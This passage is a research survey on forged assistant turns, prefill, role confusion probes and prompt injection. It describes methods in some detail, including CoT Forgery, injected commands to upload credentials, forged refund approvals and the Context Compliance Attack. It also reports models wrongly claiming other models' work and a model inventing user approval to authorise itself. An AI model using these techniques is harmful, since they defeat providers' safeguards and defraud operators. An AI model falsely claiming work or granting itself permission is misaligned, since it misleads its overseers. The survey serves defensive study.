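The gap between resistance and detection widened when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with more serious questions, using 331 items about power-seeking and everyday ethics. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it attributed the problem to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. After a forged turn that called it immoral to wake a niece for school, it reversed the judgment and described its first response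 as "overthinking it to an absurd degree". If the shop's assistant behaved like this, it might refuse to honour a forged promise of a refund and still apologise to the customer for making it.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found the same habit when the tampering happened in the middle of a reply. Whenever one of 19 open-weight models wrote "the", his software replaced it with an unrelated word and let the model continue. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies contained a remark that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall stated that a word had been substituted. The replies tended to attribute the odd word to a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. One model, asked how many days there are in a week, added "My mistake!" after "Rowboat" appeared in its output. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, some in compressed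 form, and Cetoli never asked them about tampering.

Asking a model directly whether a turn is its own doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to a model's written reasoning, and Cetoli describes its detection rates as modest. The wording of the question also matters, because a model can call a sentence an accident without suspecting that anyone inserted it. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) scores answers about whether the model meant the output separately from answers about whether someone tampered with it.

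### Which cues the guesses use

Style had a large effect on whether Claude models flagged a forgery. When Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Rephrasing barely affected resistance, which depended on what the text argued for. Opus 4.5's odds of resisting were 32 times higher when the text opposed its preference than when it agreed.

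Some models that seemed unable to detect insertions did so when given a stronger cue. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of insertions rewritten in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks, but 96% of those rewritten in "uwu", a cutesy internet dialect. DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% of the uwu insertions. The researchers caution that such a strange style might also prompt a model to role-play, which would make these figures hard to compare with the others.

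In longer and more realistic transcripts, models used cues unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts from several models and asked each model which ones it had written. Their evaluation software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. These tags were invisible in the normal viewer but present in the raw request, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. On chat transcripts, its measured attribution rate fell from 34% to 10% when the researchers removed the tags.

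Success was another misleading cue. On the transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim authorship if the fix had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini answered that it had done the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error. It answered "not me" to SWE-bench transcripts almost regardless of who had written them, including most of its own successful ones. A test that used only other models' transcripts would have made it look like an excellent detector. Describing the attack in detail in the question raised its balanced accuracy on these transcripts from 54% to 86%.

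To compare models on equal terms, Wang and colleagues also showed 14 of them the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one assistant turn replaced by another model's text, and asked how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original, so guessing would score 0.50. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.36, meaning it usually rated the originals as more suspicious. The original turns came from public datasets and not from the model under test, so these scores are weaker evidence of self-recognition than they may appear. Opus 4.6 was detecting that one turn didn't match the others, which a careful human reader could also do.

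When the researchers asked the models to continue the conversation, without asking about tampering, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned it. In one conversation, the researchers had replaced a turn with an irrelevant passage about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100 when asked, but when told to continue, it ignored the passage and carried on with the original subject.

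### Lower uncertainty on the model's own text

A model may respond differently to its own text even when nobody asks about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$, and entropy is measured in nats. Suppose that after the words "I need to check that", the shop's model gives "order" a probability of 97% and three other words 1% each. The term for "order" is about 0.03 and the other three add 0.14, so the entropy is 0.17 nats. If all four words were equally likely, the entropy would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. A related measure, surprisal, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears. In the first case, the surprisal would be 0.03 nats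 for "order" and 4.6 nats for any of the other three words.

Researchers call text that a model generated itself in the current interaction on-policy, and text from anywhere else off-policy. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower for on-policy text. Some of that gap could come from one model's prose being more predictable than another's, so they had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has had no chat training, showed no such difference.

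The effect also depends on model size. In models with about 2 billion parameters, entropy was roughly the same on their own answers as on other models' answers. At about 70 billion parameters, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own. This does not fit well with the paper's summary, which describes the threefold to fourfold difference as holding across sizes. The larger ratio probably also reflects the assistant label and the kind of text, which each affect entropy separately.

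OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, gives some idea of where the effect comes from. The base model didn't show it. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text appeared in an assistant turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended the effect to text in user turns and text with no markers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap. The effect of fine-tuning is surprising because the example dialogues give the model no practice at distinguishing its own words from others'. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that training may make a model more confident in assistant turns. Its confident output would then contain few surprises, which would make it more confident still.

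They found some evidence for the last step. They added a single token to a fixed context and measured how much the entropy changed, and the results roughly followed a line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

$S$ is the surprisal of the added token, $H$ is the entropy just before it and $\Delta H$ is the change that follows. When a model samples from its own probabilities, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so the first term on the right averages zero. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for plain web text but strongly negative in chat format, so entropy in a chat falls even when each token is exactly as surprising as expected. More surprising tokens raise it again. The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that track surprise, and shifting the activations along them changed the output entropy accordingly.

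A signal of this kind can exist without showing up in the reply. In Cetoli's experiment, surprisal after the swapped words rose by 0.06 to 0.54 nats in all 19 models, but almost none of their replies identified what had happened. gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies.

This mechanism does not require a record of who wrote the text. Surprisal depends on the tokens and the weights, so a forged sentence made of words the model was likely to generate would have no higher surprisal than a genuine one.

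### Comparing a reply with what the model was about to say

When someone does ask, a model could answer by estimating afresh what it would have said, or by using the prediction already present in its earlier activations. Lindsey (2026) tested which method models use in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

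Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added a pattern of activity associated with "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the forced reply. The model now often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word, as a control for the effect of interference alone, didn't work, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply. The model's judgment therefore seems to depend partly on activations from before the reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey notes that he used few prompts and that models never encounter this kind of interference in training.

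A LessWrong reader of the summary *emergent introspective awareness in large language models* was puzzled by this because they understood that a model generates each turn's response separately. Both can be true, because even if the server has discarded everything from the previous call, the model processes the whole conversation again. It recomputes the same activations on the sentence, including the same prediction about what should follow. The stored and recomputed predictions are the same, and neither shows whether the model produced the reply.

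Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to think of a food and describe it, the chat version tends to settle on a topic before its first word. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the user had asked about haggis. They also told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it whether this had happened.

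To find the source of the verdict, the researchers replaced the cached results for the user's message with those from a different message. For example, suppose the user wrote "think of a food" and the model correctly flagged an opening about haggis as prefilled. Swapping in the cached results for a request about haggis makes the stored plan match the text. Across five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model label its own freely written answers as prefilled on all eight topics tested.

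The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. So the model seems to make this comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The comparison also appears to be separate from the process that lowers entropy. Applying only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the whole effect. This may help explain why models can register a disturbance without reporting it. These results come from one model and a handful of simple prompts.

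Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he injected a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed. Large open models could often detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably name the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete ones.

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the activations disagree with the text, which ordinary software doesn't do. In normal use, the model's plan for its reply comes from the customer's words and whatever precedes them, so the plan will be the same whether the next turn is genuine or forged. A forged turn that follows the plan will pass the comparison.

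### How imitation defeats detection

The limits of guessing can be stated exactly. Let $F$ be the set of replies that a model flags as forged. Genuine replies fall into $F$ with probability $p(F)$, which is the false alarm rate, and forged ones with probability $q(F)$, the detection rate. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(F) - p(F)}{2}$$

With a detection rate of 34% and no false alarms, this gives 67%, close to Opus 4.5's score on insertions in its reasoning. If a forger's replies follow the model's own distribution, $q$ equals $p$ and the score falls to 50% whatever the model flags. The simplest case is a genuine reply copied word for word.

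Imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Wang and colleagues gave the forging model five of the target's genuine answers as examples and had it rewrite the false text.

| Where the false text went | Flagged by Opus 4.5, standard forgery | Flagged after imitation | Most common reason given for flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | odd structure (97%) |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% | unfamiliar voice (77%) |
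| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% | unfamiliar voice (69%) |

The reasons in the last column come from a separate analysis of the explanations Opus 4.5 gave when it flagged a text. One explanation could include several reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been much better at detection, but its detection rate fell from 89% to 4% on reasoning and from 66% to 3% on the start of an answer. Resistance fell by less, which makes sense if it depends mainly on what the text argues for.

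A forger usually wants the model to act on something it wouldn't have said, so copying the model's style can't remove all the evidence of forgery. How much remains depends on the application. If the shop's assistant approves most refunds, a forged refund approval for order 1042 looks like something it would normally write. Nothing in the conversation would reveal that no approval took place, so the shop would need to check something outside the text, such as its order database or a signature on the history.

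### Inserted turns in safety tests

Safety researchers also insert assistant turns to see how a model behaves in situations it would rarely reach on its own. In one test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. They cut each transcript off partway and had a model continue as though it had taken the earlier actions itself. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

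Newer models may do better on this test because they are better behaved. They may also recognise that the earlier turns aren't theirs, in which case the test may not show how they would behave if they had written those turns themselves. When asked, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these transcripts.

That 88% is difficult to interpret. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had behaved this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct, and Opus 4.6's answers on SWE-bench show how badly a model can err by disowning its own work. The question also suggested that text might have been inserted, a possibility models almost never raised unprompted in ordinary conversations. In the preference tests, detection and resistance were barely correlated across models (0.08). Recognition could therefore be inflating the good scores, but there isn't yet much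 evidence that it is.

Asvin G. and Lindsey point to a broader problem that exists whether or not the model can report the insertion. An opening that conflicts with the model's plan raises the model's entropy, so the model may behave differently after inserted text than it naturally would. This affects both training on inserted text and testing with it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report detection and resistance separately, and check the raw requests for hidden tags and other formatting differences. They also advise making inserted turns more realistic in high-stakes tests. Their imitation experiment suggests that evaluators could do this by writing the turns from samples of the model's own answers, as a forger would.

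## How models judge who is speaking

Escaping typed markers doesn't stop the shop's customer from writing, in the assistant's usual tone, "I've checked order 1042 and approved the refund." This can cause what Ye and colleagues call role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as belonging to a role other than the one it is tagged with and gives it that role's authority.

Earlier studies found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged. The model may misidentify the text's role, or it may identify the role correctly and then ignore it. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's activations.

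### How role probes work

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text. In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags tends to be a question or a request, and text inside reasoning tags sounds like analysis. A probe trained on these conversations to predict roles could therefore score well by responding to style, without learning anything about the tags.

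Ye and colleagues removed that overlap by putting the same text inside each set of tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each, taken from two collections of pretraining text. Their plain-language account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), gives the example of an advertisement for a barbecue class that appears once as a user message, once as a tool result and so on.

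They then ran the model on all 1,250 sequences and kept the activations for the tokens of each passage, leaving out the tags themselves. A model processes its input in a series of stages called layers. At each layer $\ell$, they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which has the form

$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{\ell,r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}$$

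Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations for token $t$, and each role $r$ has its own weights $w$ and constant $b$. The probe is linear, so it can only detect differences along straight directions in the activations. It outputs a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call these probabilities Userness, Assistantness, Toolness, Systemness and CoTness (after "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning). They mostly report scores from the middle layers.

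Since the words are the same in all five copies, only the effect of the tags can help the probe. But many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant turn, so the final answer always comes later, and a probe could learn position instead of role. To prevent this, the researchers placed random filler of varying length in the reasoning before each assistant copy, and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

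They accepted a probe only if it classified new neutral text accurately and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The second check may slightly favour probes that respond to style, because style and tags agree in those conversations. But the probes could not have learned about style from their training data.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

The first test used gpt-oss-20b and a conversation about growing tomatoes that had two user questions, each followed by the model's reasoning and answer. The researchers scored the conversation with its correct tags, then with no tags, and then with user tags around all of it.

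| Text, by original author | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With user tags around everything, the reasoning scored only 2% for Userness and the answers 1%. The probe had learned only what tags do to activations, so something else about the text must shift activations the way tags do. Ye and colleagues attribute this to style. The model's reasoning opens with "The user wants" and continues in clipped fragments that appear in neither the user's text nor the final answers.

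They conclude that the model can't distinguish sounding like a role from being that role. The data better support a narrower claim in a footnote, that style and tags overlap along the directions a linear probe can read. The activations may still differ between tagged and imitated reasoning in ways the probe doesn't detect. "Style" is also a broad term here, because removing the tags left the conversation in order. Each answer still followed a question about its subject, which may have helped to identify it.

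### Four models, and the assistant role

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations from two public datasets. They kept the human messages and had each model write the replies, so the assistant text would be in that model's style. This time they put the whole conversation in tool tags, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page.

| Model | User text: Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Assistant text: Assistantness in assistant tags | Assistantness in tool tags |
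|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The tool tags lowered the scores by only 2 to 12 percentage points, and Toolness never reached 20%. If the tags alone determined the scores, both tool-tag columns would be near zero. The percentages here aren't directly comparable with those from the tomato conversation, because the probes seem to have chosen among only three roles. Ye and colleagues give the chance level as about 33%.

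The assistant figures are the most relevant to forged assistant turns. Text in the model's own voice scored 85% to 98% for Assistantness inside tool tags, and 92% inside user tags in the tomato conversation. A customer who imitates the shop's assistant well could therefore produce text that the model represents much like the assistant's real replies. But Ye and colleagues' main attacks imitate reasoning and user commands. They did not run one that imitates the assistant's replies, so they didn't test whether a model would act on a promise in such text as if it had made the promise earlier.

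A high Assistantness score indicates that the activations resemble those of text in an assistant turn, whoever wrote it. It doesn't mean that the model recognises the text as its own work, because the probe learned how assistant tags affect the activations of passages from pretraining data, which the model hadn't written.

### Why training allows the wrong cue

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the right way to track roles is simple. The model only has to find the most recent special token that opens a message and read the role name after it. A two-layer transformer could do this.

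A model can do well in training without learning this method, because shortcuts work just as well on ordinary conversations. Short instructions usually come from users, and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. A model that relies on the wording therefore makes almost the same predictions as one that relies on the special tokens, and their training losses are nearly equal. Their predictions differ only when the wording suggests one role and the tokens mark another, and the training data may contain few such conversations unless the developer includes them on purpose.

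Edelman and colleagues disagree with Ye and colleagues about how much style explains models' judgments of who is speaking. They asked models who had sent a passage in a conversation. Some conversations had content that suggested the wrong speaker and no misleading formatting, while others had misleading formatting and random, neutral words. Both kinds of conversation often fooled every model, but some models relied more on content and others more on formatting, so style seems to be one cue among several.

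Position is another cue, at least for the system role in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% for Systemness, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. In the shop's case, standing instructions might lose some of their authority if the application places them later in the conversation.

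The probe scores also partly predicted which instruction the model would follow when system and user instructions conflicted. On 160 such prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness scored 0.74 as a predictor, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.59 for prompt length alone.

### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues imitated reasoning because models are meant to trust their own reasoning. Reasoning would be of little use if a model had to re-argue every conclusion before acting on it. For each of 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, they had another language model write a passage in the target model's reasoning style that concluded the request was allowed. They then sent the request and the forged reasoning together in a single user message, an attack they call CoT Forgery.

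They tried this on six OpenAI models. The requests succeeded at most 4% of the time without the forgery and about 60% of the time overall with it. The success rate with the forgery was over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family. In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

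Two variations suggest why. In the first, the forged reasoning gave an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and the attack worked about as often as with a plausible one (60% against 63%). In the second, the researchers had the forgery rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Style affected success far more than the quality of the argument did, which is hard to explain if the model was weighing the arguments.

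On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic two-word phrase reduced the success rate from 61% to 42%, and turning the clipped fragments into full sentences reduced it to 26%. Changing the pronouns had little effect. The 61% baseline is puzzling because the paper elsewhere reports a rate above 80% for this model, so the relative drops are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

The probes gave similar results. On average, forged reasoning scored 79% for CoTness, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%, perhaps because the forgeries contained more of the typical phrases. The score started low in each forgery and rose through the passage. Forgeries rewritten into ordinary prose averaged 29%. Across 626 attempts, half in each style, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Part of this increase reflects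 the same difference between styled and rewritten forgeries, since the attempts include both.

### Declaring a role in plain text

The same approach doesn't work for ordinary prompt injection, where an attacker hides a user-like command in tool output, because users don't share one style that a researcher could remove. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the command fixed and changed the text around it. They found that writing "User:" before the command is enough to raise its Userness, even though the label is ordinary text inside a tool result. People typed the same label by hand in the days of GPT-3.

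A label can affect the command that follows it because each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it. Real tags affect the text after them in the same way. The researchers measured Userness only on the tokens of the command, so the label's own words didn't count towards the score.

The full experiment placed the command inside 212 templates. Of these, 73 stated the role in plain text, 109 imitated or altered chat markers (mostly those of other models), and 30 gave no role. Templates that declared the user role made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

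They then ran 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, each time placing a randomly chosen template in one of ten Wikipedia articles. The agent obeyed the command in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. To check whether this only reflected the declared role, they fitted a regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,d_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,d_{\text{tool}}$$

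Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, $u$ is Userness (from 0 to 1), and each $d$ is 1 if the template declared that role and 0 otherwise. For a given declared role, raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

The baseline in this equation is the template that labels a command as the assistant's. At a Userness of 0.3, the equation gives such a command a 41% chance of success, compared with 62% for a command labelled as the user's and 27% for one labelled as a tool's. This is the closest the paper comes to a behavioural test of the assistant label. However, it tests commands rather than false claims about the past, such as a customer typing "Assistant:" before a refund promise that was never made.

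### Whether the confusion causes the compliance

These results show that role scores predict success, but not that role confusion causes it. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), rebuilt the main experiments for gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction as the original ones. But Mogford argued that style might affect the probe's score and the model's compliance separately. The score would then predict success without measuring anything the model acts on.

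To test this, Mogford used steering, which changes a model's activations directly without changing the text. Using 16 harmful questions, each with a styled and a rewritten forgery, Mogford pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction. This changed CoTness but barely affected how often the forgeries succeeded. Even when both versions had a CoTness of about 0.93, the styled forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten ones 25%.

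That result is not good evidence against the paper, because Mogford's control also failed. Steering along the difference between successful and refused attempts should have changed the outcome if the method worked, but it had almost no effect either. Mogford then replaced the activations of a successful forgery with those of its rewritten version, which cut success from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size lowered success as much, so this didn't show that role was responsible.

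Two other findings made Mogford lean towards seeing role confusion as a by-product. About 95% of the difference in activations between styled and rewritten forgeries lay outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. Neither finding is strong evidence, because they come from only 16 questions and one model.

One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply to Mogford that the probe's directions measure the model's role feature and are not the place to intervene. The author said the case for causation rests on an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Economists use this method to study causes they can't control. In the agent trials, the instrumental variable is the template around the command. Compliance can't have caused the Userness score,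 because the researchers measured the score before the model generated anything. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real tags and plain-text declarations, and affect compliance. The author argued that such a factor would be role identity, or part of it, but conceded that the case is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that the template affects compliance only through the perceived role. A line that attributes a command to the user may also mark it as an instruction that someone, no matter who, wants carried out. If this counts as part of role identity, the argument still works, but it no longer shows specifically that the model mistook the speaker.

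Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, provide more direct evidence from smaller models. They studied whether a model represents a passage as an instruction to carry out or as data to process. For example, a user might ask the model to execute a request for a sum, or to summarise a note containing the same request. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe separated the two cases with a score of about 0.92, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks in the probe's training data.

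Yu and colleagues then altered Qwen's activations along the instruction-data direction while it chose between two tools. Between layers 8 and 16 this never changed the choice, although a probe could already identify the role there. Between layers 18 and 22 it changed 82% to 98% of choices. They took the replacement activations from requests for the other tool, so the test shows that the direction affects behaviour but not that the role itself does. The test also shows that a probe can identify a role accurately at a layer where changing it has little effect. Something similar might explain why Mogford's steering failed, though Mogford used a different model.

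In a separate test with injected commands, Yu and colleagues reduced the instruction component at layer 24. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. This result makes it more likely that something close to role perception contributes to prompt injection. But they tested the distinction between instructions and data, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model would mistake a customer's text for its own.

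### Newer models

Ye and colleagues probed four models, all with publicly available weights and between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The success curves come from gpt-oss-20b alone, which may be an unusually favourable case. Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested had a clear linear separation between user and assistant text, but that fewer had one for reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles especially well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model and used Systemness as a signal of prompt injection, with scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.50 is chance. This adaptation was exploratory and placed untrusted text in user messages, so it isn't a direct replication.

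According to the write-up, last updated in June 2026, the leading closed models now mostly resist CoT Forgery, though Ye and colleagues give no figures. They think the models have learned to distrust their own reasoning, because the models respond to forgeries with remarks to the effect that the text doesn't sound like their thinking. That is still a judgment based on style. If a model can't tell which passages are its own reasoning, it has to distrust all of them, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. This argument is plausible, but Ye and colleagues haven't measured the effect.

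A model can resist one forgery without tracking roles correctly. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported testing newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, with tool results that imitated the content and formatting of a user's message. In a simple set of office and household tasks, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the false user's task more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. The tasks were harmless, so their source was the only reason to refuse them.

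Willison (2026) overstated the original paper's result in describing it as confirmation that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. The probes show a tendency to confuse the two that varies with the model and the cue. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, repeated the paper's conclusion that defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole until models perceive roles properly. A reader commented on the post that better role perception wouldn't end the problem either, because even a complete redesign wouldn't make it infallible. The reader argued that cybercrime is so widespread because people have never been close to infallible themselves.

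### When a model takes its own text for the user's

Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes what sounds like a user's command in its own turn, then treats it in later turns as a real instruction from the user. For example, the shop's assistant might end a reply with "Yes, please refund it to my card" and proceed on the next call as though the customer had agreed.

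Here the stop token works and every label is correct. The invented approval is in an assistant turn, whereas in a runaway reply the model opens a new user turn and fills it in. The danger is greatest for agents, because people use the user role to authorise actions with serious consequences, and an agent that makes this mistake can give itself permission.

Ye and colleagues cite four reports of this behaviour but don't give a rate. In their published tests, they also never put user-style text inside assistant tags, although their theory predicts that it would score high for Userness there. The shop's application wouldn't have to rely on the model's judgment in this case, because its message list would contain no user message approving the refund.

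## Assistant turns written by whoever calls the model

Checking the message list for a customer's approval only helps if nobody but the shop can write to that list. A customer who types role markers or imitates the assistant's style does so because they can't write to the list directly. The caller, meaning whoever sends the request to the model, can put "assistant" in a message's role field and any text in its content field. The template will then wrap the text in genuine markers, even if the model didn't write it. Escaping has no effect because the text contains no marker to escape.

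Most providers invite programmers to write assistant turns through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call a model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* has an example headed "Manually construct a past conversation". Anthropic calls such turns "synthetic assistant messages". AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* says that the caller specifies the earlier turns on Amazon's cloud service too. Anthropic's *Create a Message* adds that the API combines consecutive messages with the same role into one turn. A caller can therefore write an assistant message and place it directly after a reply that Claude generated, and the model will receive the two as a single turn.

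The shop's server is the caller, and it holds the secret key to the shop's account with the provider. Customers type into a box on a web page and can't access the list of messages. But some applications keep the conversation in the customer's browser and forward whatever the browser sends back. A customer can then edit the assistant's earlier replies before they reach the model, and so has as much control over the history as the shop's developer.

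### Ordinary reasons to write the assistant's turns

Developers often start a conversation with a few invented exchanges. The shop might show its assistant politely handling a late parcel and a missing receipt, so that the model continues in the same manner. Both these examples and a fixed greeting require the API to accept complete assistant turns that no model generated. In *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer adds a hard-coded bot message to a stored conversation, then asks the model what the message was.

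For prefill, the caller must be able to leave the last assistant turn unfinished, so that the model continues it instead of starting a new one. In one Anthropic example, the user asks for the Latin word for "ant" and gives three options, the caller starts the answer with "The answer is (", and a one-token limit restricts the model to adding the letter. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends the technique for skipping introductory remarks and for enforcing formats such as JSON, a notation for structured data. In its worked example, the prefill is a single opening brace. The guide also suggests starting a reply with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in role during a long game.

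Applications also edit histories that have become too long or cluttered. According to Anthropic, the most common edit is deleting a reminder that software added after the previous batch of tool results. The next most common is dropping or summarising old turns. Anthropic recommends putting the summary in a user message with the next instruction and omitting all earlier turns. The caller can do this without writing anything in the assistant's name, as long as the API accepts an incomplete history.

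When a conversation moves to another model, the new model receives assistant turns that it didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's reasoning and the request still succeeds. Opus therefore receives Fable's replies as if they were its own. Software that switches between providers may also have to invent messages to satisfy each provider's rules. OpenClaw, an agent framework, adds artificial tool results where the history lacks them, and for Google's models it puts a very short user message before a history that starts with an assistant turn.

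Callers need the most freedom to write assistant turns when they are testing a model. A developer might replay a conversation that went badly to see whether new instructions fix it, which requires exact control over every turn. Safety researchers also need to insert actions the model never took, as Wang and colleagues did with their transcripts of misconduct.

### Who is misled, and what the writer gains

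In most of these cases, the model receives text labeled with the wrong author, so a false label alone doesn't make a turn a forgery in any troubling sense. It also matters whom the turn misleads and what authority its writer gains.

A developer who writes the shop's greeting as an assistant turn gains nothing, because the developer already controls the system instructions and could have put the same content there. A customer can ask for a refund but can't grant one. If the customer edits the history in a browser and puts "I've approved the refund" in an assistant turn, the sentence looks like the shop's decision instead of a customer's claim. This misleads the model, and also the shop if its software acts on the reply.

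A developer can also forge an assistant turn to get around the provider's rules. The shop can decide how its assistant handles refunds, but its role doesn't allow it to bypass what the provider has decided the model should refuse to do for anyone.

Safety tests are hard to classify because researchers who insert assistant turns showing misconduct mean to mislead the model. By a strict definition, their transcripts are forgeries. But the researchers are entitled to see the result, and they don't use the forged turns to get anything from anyone else.

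A request doesn't show why an assistant turn was written. A turn that approves a refund for order 1042 could be part of a sample dialogue or a customer's attempt at fraud, and the API would receive the same message list in both cases. A provider that tried to stop forgery by inspecting message lists would also block many ordinary requests.

### The Context Compliance Attack

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft used caller-written history to get around providers' refusals. Their method, the Context Compliance Attack, works because most APIs are stateless, so the server has no record of its own to compare with the history it receives.

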